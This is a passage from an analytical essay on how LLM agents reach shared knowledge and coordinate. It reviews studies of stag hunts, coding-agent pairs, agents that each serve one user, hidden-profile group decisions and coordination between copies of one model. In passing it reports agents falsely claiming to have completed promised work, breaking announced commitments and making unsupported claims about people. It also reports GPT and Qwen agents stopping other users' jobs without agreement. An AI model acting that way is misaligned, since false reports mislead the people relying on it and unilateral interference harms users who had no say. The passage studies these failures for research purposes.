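The undisclosed prompts also left out the number of players. With a full broadcast, that was their only difference from the ordinary prompts, and the omission alone raised the success rate from 77 to 100 per cent. But it can't explain why the disclosed groups succeeded in 70 per cent of rounds with a full broadcast and only 5 per cent in a ring, since both prompts gave the number. Most of the gap between 5 and 100 per cent therefore needs another explanation.

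Leaving out the number of players also makes it harder to tell what the agents believed. An agent in the ring saw two other players' words and may have thought there were only three players. It would then have needed only 0.55 confidence in each of the others, if their choices were independent. An outer agent in the star may have thought it had a single partner. These beliefs would also be false, but the agents wouldn't share them. In the ring, A would think the group was A, B and D, while B would think it was A, B and C.

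The disclosed prompts also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" In a full broadcast, this question and the note about visibility together made little difference, since the gap between 70 and 77 per cent is within the margin of error. The question may have had more effect when there really were unseen players. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, the needless warning about saboteurs lowered the success rate and roughly doubled the time groups took to agree.

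El Mir and colleagues conjecture that disclosure makes agents reason about the unseen players' intentions, but they didn't measure what the agents believed. An agent that copied the words it saw, without any belief about what others had heard, would also have succeeded in the undisclosed ring. Researchers could ask the agents how many players there were and what each had heard. They could also restore the number of players to the undisclosed prompt and see whether agents noticed that a word was missing.

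### One player that lies

In another test, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always chose hare, which made group success impossible. Every agent saw all the messages and past moves. The table shows how often the other agents chose stag, in per cent.

| Deceptive players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
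| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One, always choosing hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two, always choosing hare | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One, choosing hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

With one such player, the others earned an average of 1.5 points per round, half what they would have got by always choosing hare. Their persistence in choosing stag is hard to justify. Someone with no prior idea of how often the player keeps its word would give it a one-third chance of choosing stag after one broken promise and a one-quarter chance after two. Trying again in round 2 is barely reasonable, and only if the other two players are certain to join in. From round 3 on, the chance is below 0.3, which is too low to justify another attempt.

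After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the trial in all 32 cases, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. In round 5 of one trial, Qwen wrote that a player had always chosen hare, but it described the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of "growing trust" and chose stag again.

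When the deceptive player chose hare only half the time, all four players chose stag together in 12 per cent of rounds. The deceptive player earned slightly more than the others, 2.64 points per round against 2.37, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

### A transcript that reverses choices

Malfunctioning software can also turn an honest choice into its opposite. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) simulated this with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in groups of copies of the same model. In their main setting, an agent that chose stag got 4 points if at least three of the five agents did so and nothing otherwise, while hare always earned 2. Stag is worth choosing if the hunt is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed. If the agents choose independently, each of the others needs to choose stag with a probability of only about 0.39.

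The agents took turns reporting their choices in a public transcript. For some agents, the simulator reversed the choice before the next agent saw it and had the same model write a new justification to match. Nobody told the agents that this could happen.

| Agents with reversed choices | Success by original choices | Success by reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

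Most of the drop to 12 per cent comes directly from the simulator reversing choices. If all five agents choose stag and it reverses four of the choices, only one stag hunter is left. The agents also responded to the transcript. An agent that had read only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had read only hare reports. With four reversed choices, the honest agent earned 1.44 points per round on average, less than the 2 points it could have earned by always choosing hare.

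The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading message, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulator reversed the moves as well as the reports. The transcript therefore correctly recorded the moves that counted and was wrong only about what the agents had originally chosen. To test misleading messages alone, the simulator would have to change only the reports. Liu and colleagues also had no comparison group of five without reversals.

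### When a broadcast can replace a public announcement

An agent's broadcast of "stag" may reach everyone, as a public announcement in logic does, but it describes a future choice and is true only if the agent then chooses stag. The payoffs in a stag hunt make it fairly likely that the agent will. An agent that expects the others to choose stag does best by choosing stag too, and one that plans to choose hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying.

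Promises are less reliable when a liar can profit from them. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested one-word messages in the public goods game that Teo used, but let players pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens because other players exploited and punished agents that signalled cooperation. When each token in the pot returned a full token to every player instead of 0.4, contributing cost nothing, and agents with messages contributed everything.

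The agents must also interpret announcements in the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, with a public announcement before each move. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents running GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of their announcements, and those running Llama 4 Maverick broke 98 per cent. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which gave the group almost its highest possible payoff. In a game closer to the stag hunt, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward, Claude Opus 4.6 agents kept every announcement. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

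In one of El Mir and colleagues' trials, every player had said "stag", but GPT-4o took differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty and chose hare.

If a channel reaches only some of the agents, a designer can add a step that informs the rest. In the star, everyone hears the hub and the hub hears everyone. Once the four agents have spoken, the hub could broadcast "all four said stag". If it is already common knowledge that the hub is honest and that its messages always arrive before the agents choose, the broadcast makes it common knowledge that all four said "stag". The agents would still have to trust one another to choose stag.

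## Coding partners and group orders

Coding agents on the same project can write to each other at length, unlike the stag hunt players, who could send only one word before each choice. The agents also have no reason to lie, yet they still misjudge what their partners are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking pairs of agents to add two features to the same open-source program.

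Each of the 652 tasks starts from a real codebase and gives each agent a written description of its own feature, but not its partner's. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. They are compatible, since Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77 per cent of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when written separately, so the agents have to coordinate.

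The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code, and neither can see the other's edits. They can message each other in plain English, and each message automatically appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. At the end, a program merges their changes, and a small language model repairs trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

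| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The last column uses the exact number of tasks solved. Khatua and colleagues' introduction puts the drop at around 50 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rounding up generously from 42 and 45. Their abstract gives an average of 30 per cent, apparently for all five models, but the counts don't support this figure. The five relative drops average 43 per cent, and the drops in percentage points average 15. An appendix gives 41 per cent, the most careful published figure, which weights easy and hard tasks equally.

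The rules let the agents divide the work as they like, so one agent could send its partner the description of its feature and make no changes itself. A pair should therefore, in principle, do about as well as a single agent. The pairs' lower scores reflect how they used their messages and divided the work.

### Agreeing where to edit

The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. Of the pairs that began with a plan, 29 per cent had conflicts, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

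However, messages didn't significantly raise the success rate for any model. With GPT-5 and an ordinary merge, pairs solved 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. When the merging program instead kept both agents' changes wherever they conflicted, both figures rose to about 27 per cent. A simple merging rule could therefore achieve most of what the agents achieved by discussing line numbers.

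Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *spatial* from *semantic* coordination. The agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. The most detailed example comes from Jinja, a library for generating web pages. Its `groupby` filter sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` setting, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The setting should be off by default, as in Jinja's existing sort filter. Agent 2 had to add `reverse`, a setting that lists the groups in descending order. Both settings belong in the first few lines of the same function.

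The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. The table follows the exchange. Entries about what an agent "seems to believe" are inferences from its messages.

| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads its own task. | Knows that `case_sensitive` must be off by default | Knows about `reverse` but not about `case_sensitive` |
| Agent 1 claims lines 1161 to 1230. Agent 2 replies that it will wait. | Knows that agent 2 knows who edits these lines first | Knows who edits these lines first |
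| Agent 1 asks agent 2 to put `reverse` directly after `case_sensitive`. | Seems to believe that agent 2 knows how to define `case_sensitive` | Has no `case_sensitive` in its own copy of the code |
| Agent 2 adds both settings itself and reports that `case_sensitive` is on by default. | Knows the correct default but doesn't correct the report | Seems to believe that the setting is on by default and that agent 1 agrees |

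The agents agreed about who would edit what until agent 1's request in the third row, where the misunderstanding begins. Agent 1 assumed that they both understood `case_sensitive` the same way, but agent 2 had never seen that part of the task. Agent 1 did mention that the default should match the sort filter, and agent 2 could have looked this up in its own copy of the code. Agent 1 could also have noticed the mistake in the report, if it was still running when the report arrived. Each agent had the information it needed but didn't draw the conclusion, as a logically omniscient agent would have.

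Khatua and colleagues think a single message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure. This may be too optimistic. In the patches they describe, agent 1 added only `case_sensitive` and agent 2 added both settings, so the first lines of the function would still have differed. Their account is inconsistent, though, because elsewhere they say each agent added both settings.

### Wrong expectations and broken promises

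To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and divided the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42 per cent).** One agent clearly says what it is doing, but the other acts as if that work didn't exist. In one case, agent A planned to call a function that B was writing, and B said exactly where it would put its code. A then wrote its own part as if B's code wouldn't be there.
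- **Commitment (32 per cent).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check.
- **Communication (26 per cent).** The agents fail to exchange the information they need. For example, one asks, "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no answer.

The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 50 attempts. The share due to wrong expectations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent.

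These failures involve different gaps in knowledge. When a question goes unanswered, the agents may not even have mutual knowledge of the plan. After a false report, the partner has a belief that isn't knowledge. But when an agent ignores a clear message, the information is already in its context, so better delivery wouldn't help.

Two agents can also agree completely and both be wrong. In one task, agent A had to rotate photographs to the correct orientation, and agent B had to crop them. They agreed that B's step would come after A's, and both expected their changes to merge without conflict. They did, but the rotation step was missing from the merged program and a test failed. The agents may well have had common belief that the finished program would rotate the photographs, but this wasn't common knowledge, because the belief was false.

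Khatua and colleagues suspect that training partly causes the wrong expectations. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, but agents on separate copies of the code have to rely on such claims. This could explain why an agent ignores its partner's announced work, but not the broken commitments, where the partner trusted a false report too readily.

Most of the proposed remedies give the partner something to check. The project's website, CooperBench, recommends commitments that a program can test, required responses to messages, and tests of the combined code before agents commit their changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* adds contract-like agreements and screen sharing. Khatua and colleagues suggest that an agent could paste the new first line of its function into a message. In the Jinja task, agent 2 could then have copied the correct default. But a model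 can paste a line that isn't in its code, so having the software send the line automatically would be safer.

### Newer models and shared discoveries

The five models in CooperBench date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But coordination between peers was still a problem in August 2026. Anthropic reported that month that agents can work together efficiently if they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

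Communication helps much more in tasks where one agent's discovery is useful to all. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team did as well as four times as many independent agents. In another test, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Their best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

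These tasks require less knowledge about partners. If one agent finds a shorter program and puts it in the directory, another can run it, measure it and build on it without knowing who else has read the file or what those agents plan to do. In CooperBench, by contrast, an agent's code can fail because of edits it has never seen. However, Park and colleagues also found that independent agents can do better when computing power is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress.

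### One agent for each user

Agents may also have to balance the wishes of different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams in which each user has a separate agent and all the agents share a limited resource. They compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every user's request. They tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in four simulated environments:

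- **API key.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI use is metered. Their jobs need more tokens than the budget allows.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers each want a correction included before a software release, but there isn't enough time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. To fit them in, the agents have to move routine appointments and rebook those patients.
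- **Personal assistant.** A group of 4, 8 or 16 people places a food order, reserves a table or books a trip together. One person has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table compares the coordinator with a team whose agents can message one another. The figures for the first two environments are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

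| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as the teams did. This environment has 25 scenarios, and the first three have 52 in total. In November 2026, Paliskara and colleagues released all but the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios.

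The coordinator starts with information that the team has only as distributed knowledge. In one API key scenario, four researchers need 288 million tokens and have a budget of 100 million. Nadia tells her agent that her 40 jobs are evidence for Monday's launch review. Rosa tells her agent that her 90-million-token job can wait until Friday. Every agent can see all the jobs and the budget on a shared dashboard, but only Rosa's agent knows that her job can wait. A coordinator would know what both researchers said, so it would see that it should drop Rosa's job before Nadia's.

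Rosa's agent could make this choice without learning anything from the others. It can see that the budget is too small and knows that its user doesn't mind waiting. But many agents in the experiment did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever took an action on the cluster fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues think the agents failed because none of them took responsibility for the shared budget. An agent may have expected another to act, but the researchers didn't measure what the agents believed about one another.

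Other agents took too much responsibility. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because cancelling a less valuable job saves tokens for better ones. A group may therefore score well while harming users whose agents had no say.

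### Orders placed before messages were read

In the group orders and bookings, information often reached the right agent too late. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, someone had sent the particular request to the agent that placed the order, or that agent's own user had made it. But the request was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The software held new messages until the agent's next turn, so an agent could place the order before seeing messages already sent to it.

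Agents fulfilled the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs when it had reached their context, and in 19 to 36 per cent when it hadn't. This comparison doesn't prove that reading the messages would help, because runs in which messages arrive early may differ in other ways. Paliskara and colleagues therefore reran failed cases with various changes to the software.

| Change | Opus 5: requests fulfilled | Sonnet 5: requests fulfilled |
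|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while its sender has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and acknowledgements from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A plain rerun succeeds fairly often because the agents behave differently each time and messages may happen to arrive early enough, but an agent can still place the order too soon. The block prevents this, and it raised the success rate by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Choosing a leader had almost no effect, since a leader can also place the order before reading the messages.

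The block gives the agent that places the order the information it lacks, but others don't necessarily know that the agent has it. Suppose Ann's agent writes to Ben's agent that Ann wants only a side dish, and Ben's agent places the order ten minutes later. Ben's agent must have read the message by then, but Ann's agent can conclude this only if it knows about the block and knows that the message arrived before the order went through.

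Greater depth requires that both agents know the rule and know that the other knows it. Suppose the rule is common knowledge and both agents can see a shared log of when messages arrive and orders go through. Once the order appears in the log after the message, it is common knowledge between them that Ben's agent had read the request. The log creates the situation that Halpern and Moses's induction rule requires, one that both agents recognise and that guarantees the fact. The agents don't need a chain of acknowledgements, which would never suffice on an unreliable channel.

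Agents may read a message and still not act on it. Even with the request in context, they failed to fulfil it in about a third to nearly half of runs. They also made edits that went against the request in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs. A block on unread messages would do little to correct the wrong expectations in CooperBench, because messages already appeared in the agents' prompts automatically.

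Some messages were also untrue. Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, found unsupported claims about people in more than half of team runs with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones, and they don't claim that the false statements caused the failed orders.

### Leaders and stated priorities

Leaders were much more useful when agents shared a token budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs and told it to decide how to divide the budget. In some versions only this leader could change the jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of team beat leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator when the leader had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value.

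With a leader, the agents no longer have to work out one another's plans or reason through long chains of "she knows that I know." If only the leader can change the jobs, Rosa's agent needs to tell it that her job can wait, but doesn't need to know what Nadia's agent knows or intends. The leader needs accurate information from the agents, but doesn't need them to know what it knows. If the leader only advises, the agents also have to follow its advice, which is why their instructions required it.

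The team with a leader beat the coordinator, but that doesn't prove that such a team is better than a single agent. The leader's instructions were to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended, "Do your best for everyone." A fairer comparison would give both the same goal. The advantage also disappeared in teams of sixteen.

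The merge queue turned out not to need a leader. In one scenario, four corrections needed a total of 130 minutes of testing, but only 105 minutes remained before the release. The agents were told that not everything would fit and that the least critical correction should wait, but not which one that was. Teams merged only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs of corrections in the right order of value, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator.

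Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priorities and had a leader announce that the last correction was dropped. The teams achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value, but in only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader when they knew the priorities. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an explicit instruction to drop the last correction, although they could have inferred this from the priorities and the time available.

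A stated order of priority gives the agents a shared rule, so they don't have to negotiate. The agent with the lowest priority can withdraw without knowing what the others believe, which frees enough time for the rest. To rely on this withdrawal, another agent must know that the lowest-priority agent has received the order and will follow it. Publishing the order where everyone can see it, along with the rule that the last correction waits, would help provide that assurance.

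Priorities also made a large difference in the clinic, where the agents could read shared notes about patients. In half of the scenarios, information about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Many agents booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71 to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios. They told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call.

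## Teams of Claude agents with unshared facts and unannounced rivals

In the clinic scenarios, one agent often had all the relevant facts about a patient and still failed to act on them. A team can also have all the facts it needs without any one agent having them all. Anthropic's report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) includes an experiment on this problem. It also describes copies of a Claude model that made the same choice without consulting each other, and agents with conflicting tasks that didn't know about each other.

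### Facts that stay with one agent

Psychologists call the problem a *hidden profile*. The facts known to everyone in a group favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Anthropic's agents, in groups of four, discussed a choice between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. A group succeeded if a majority voted for the better option. Each model played 400 episodes.

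| Who decides | Share of right choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Near 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents running another Claude model | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |

If the agents had voted by tossing coins, at least three of the four would have chosen the better option in 31 per cent of episodes. The best of the other models did little better than this, and the worst did much worse, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

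The right choice was distributed knowledge from the start, but in most of the other models' groups it never became mutual knowledge.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents have to decide where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, which has well-supplied hotels, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails but not its driveway. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

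| Agent | What only this agent knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together imply that the bridge will soon be under water, and the other two suggest that fire has closed the tunnel. That leaves North Hill. But none of the four facts looks decisive on its own. A high river doesn't matter much if it isn't about to rise, so agent 1 has no obvious reason to mention it.

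Agent 1 also doesn't know that the others lack this fact, because Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that their information differed. If it assumes that everyone has read the same facts, it has no reason to report this one. The stag hunt players in the undisclosed ring may have made a similar assumption, but the words hidden from them agreed with the ones they saw, whereas the hidden facts in a hidden profile support a different choice from the visible ones.

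Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 per cent. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 per cent.

### Failing to tell

To find out where groups go wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks.

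| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| A dedicated agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of guided exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents could nearly always find the right answer once they had the facts, so they failed mainly because they didn't share them with one another. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 55 per cent of the full set of 65 tasks with ordinary discussion, so 17 per cent is suspiciously low for a sample of 18. The scores of 93 and 98 per cent don't depend on that comparison.

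In the last row, the software attached the facts to the messages. Asking agents to share them worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23 per cent with ordinary instructions, 37 per cent when told that agents might have different information, and 47 per cent when told to share everything they had. So even agents told to share everything kept some facts back or mentioned them too late.

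If everyone reads these first messages, and everyone knows this, all the facts become common knowledge at once. If the agents are ideal reasoners, the right choice also becomes common knowledge. The guided exchange achieves part of this with less text. Each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong, which makes the agent look for evidence against that option.

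Discussion helped less in larger groups, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only five to seven tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Failing to believe

After an agent reports a fact, the others still have to give it the right weight. Anthropic counted only final votes, so its results don't show how often agents kept quiet and how often their partners dismissed what they said.

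Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, separately tested how models weigh facts. They gave each model a list of all the facts in a hidden profile, with the names of the agents who held each one. The misleading facts had four names beside them and the useful ones had one. Removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The models had evidently given a fact more weight because more agents held it.

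This would make sense if the four agents had each observed the fact independently. But Imel and colleagues had assigned the same fact to all four, so four names were no better evidence than one. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people and call it the *common-knowledge effect*. The name is a little misleading here, because the effect depends on how many members have the information, not on what they know about one another.

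Stronger models may be less prone to this. When the agents in Li and colleagues' experiment disclosed everything, the groups nearly always chose correctly, even though each shared fact appeared four times and each private fact only once. Two of the models that Imel and colleagues tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Favouring rare facts does not always help, because a fact that only one agent has can be misleading. Imel and colleagues varied who held the useful and the misleading facts. On average, a summary that kept the rarest facts led to no better decisions than one that kept facts at random.

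An agent that believes every uncorroborated report is also easy to deceive. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could eventually identify the liar. In a hidden profile, the team may have no second report to check the decisive fact against.

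### Exchanging opinions instead of facts

Agents can also share the wrong kind of information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which agent 1 knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and agent 2 knows which one arrived. All combinations are equally likely, so each agent should put the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever it sees. They learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but if they exchange the connector types, they know whether the two match.

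After two agents exchange probabilities, it can be common knowledge that both say 50 per cent, which is the agreement Aumann's theorem requires, even though the pair has distributed knowledge of the answer. Agents can therefore have common knowledge of everyone's opinion and still be completely ignorant of the facts that would settle the matter. A group that starts a hidden-profile task by asking each agent which option it prefers can get stuck in much the same way.

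Chu and Shen tested a harder version in which the capacity and temperature rating also had to be suitable. A standard formula for combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, for all three models tested. When a program passed on the specifications themselves, the models answered all 60 correctly.

Asking first can also help. In another task, one agent had a table of error codes and the other knew which code mattered. Their messages could contain only 64 tokens in total. When a program sent as much of the table as would fit, the two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent first named the code, they answered all 100 correctly. The agent with the table can learn from the question which of its facts is relevant, whereas agent 1 didn't know that its fact about the river was relevant.

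Complete information wasn't always enough either. When the larger Qwen model received an entire table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. When it was allowed to reason for longer, it got all 25 right from the same message.

### The key-and-door proposal

None of these experiments measures whether a group reaches common knowledge. Song and colleagues propose to do this with their key-and-door task, which appears in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*. The agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and then have to unlock a door together. All their messages go into a transcript that every agent can see. Song and colleagues would credit the group with approximate common knowledge of the colour when three conditions hold:

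- The agents agree about the colour and about what the others believe.
- They confirm this to one another, with messages such as "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes its mind for at least three turns.

They plan to compare agents that chat freely, agents that have to state their own beliefs, and agents that also have to state what others believe and acknowledge it. They expect the last group to agree most reliably, at least 90 per cent of the time. So far they have published only the design and these expectations.

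A group that settles too early on East Town could satisfy all three conditions and still be wrong, since its members would agree, confirm that they agreed and stick to their choice. The conditions therefore fit common belief better than common knowledge, and they directly check only two levels of common belief. The task also seems easier than a hidden profile in one respect, because an agent that discovers the colour will almost certainly see that it matters.

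Another problem is that the team may try the door only after meeting the conditions, so its success can't show whether they were necessary. Some groups should be free to try earlier. If they opened the door just as often after one agent had announced the colour, the acknowledgements would be unnecessary. That is quite possible, because the transcript is public.

### Copies that choose alike

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging facts if they are similar enough. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game, Anthropic started copies of one model at the same time. Of 30 agents, 18 created a branch (a separate line of changes in a shared code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

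This similarity can partly substitute for common knowledge. If two agents need to meet in a branch but can't communicate, they succeed if both choose the same name, even if neither has thought about the other. If agents chose names as those 30 did, a random pair would both pick "mvp-game-loop" 35 per cent of the time. That rate is remarkable for a free choice of name but too low to rely on, and for a random group of four it falls to 11 per cent.

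An agent that chose "mvp-game-loop" could be somewhat more confident that another agent had made the same choice, since 17 of the other 29 (59 per cent) had. In the electronic mail game, this would be enough for an agent that needs to be one third sure of its partner, but not for one that needs to be two thirds sure.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such coordination with 13 models. Copies of a model played a game once, without messages, and their only information about the other players was that they ran the same model. The researchers hoped each copy would predict the others by considering what it would do itself, an idea known as *superrationality*. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, 0 meant that the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 meant the worst joint result.

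In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all cases. Most of the smaller open models did fairly well when both players gained by choosing the same action. But several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, because the copies kept making the same choice. The open models also did much worse in games between teams of two or three, especially with three actions instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two stronger models in teams.

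The experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned about their copies. Every model knew that its partner was a copy, so there was no comparison group of copies that didn't know this. Two copies that never thought about each other might have matched just as often.

Matching can also leave agents worse off, even when they do it perfectly and can predict one another's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

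### When copies need to differ

Similarity makes it harder for agents to divide up work. Anthropic reports that parallel Claude agents worked well when each could pick a different failing test. But when they all tried to compile the Linux kernel, they hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. In another experiment, agents competed for places in a job queue and flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

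Knowing that the others are copies doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two copies see the same two bugs, and each reasons, "My copy will probably take the first one, so I'll take the second." They will both take the second. If they always respond to the same input in the same way, further reasoning can't lead them to different choices unless something makes their inputs different.

The simplest solution is to number the agents and make it common knowledge that agent 1 takes the first bug, agent 2 the second, and so on. Random numbers also work if ordinary software generates them, since the agents' own "random" choices may be alike. If each of 30 agents adds a random number from 1 to 10,000 to its branch name, the chance that at least two names match is only about 4 per cent.

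### What an agent must know about its copies

Two copies may match by luck of their training. To *rely* on matching, an agent needs to know several things about the other:

- It runs the same version of the same model.
- It has the same relevant input, including its instructions, its memory of earlier events and the order in which it sees the options.
- The model's choice varies little when the input stays the same.
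- It also knows that it is dealing with a copy, if the choice depends on this.

Whether agents choose the same option can depend on the order in which they see the options. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, but giving models more time to reason didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Two copies that choose the first item will match if their lists are in the same order, but may well fail to match otherwise.

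Other-Play addresses the same difficulty in Hanabi. Agents from different companies have less to go on, because different models may find different options obvious.

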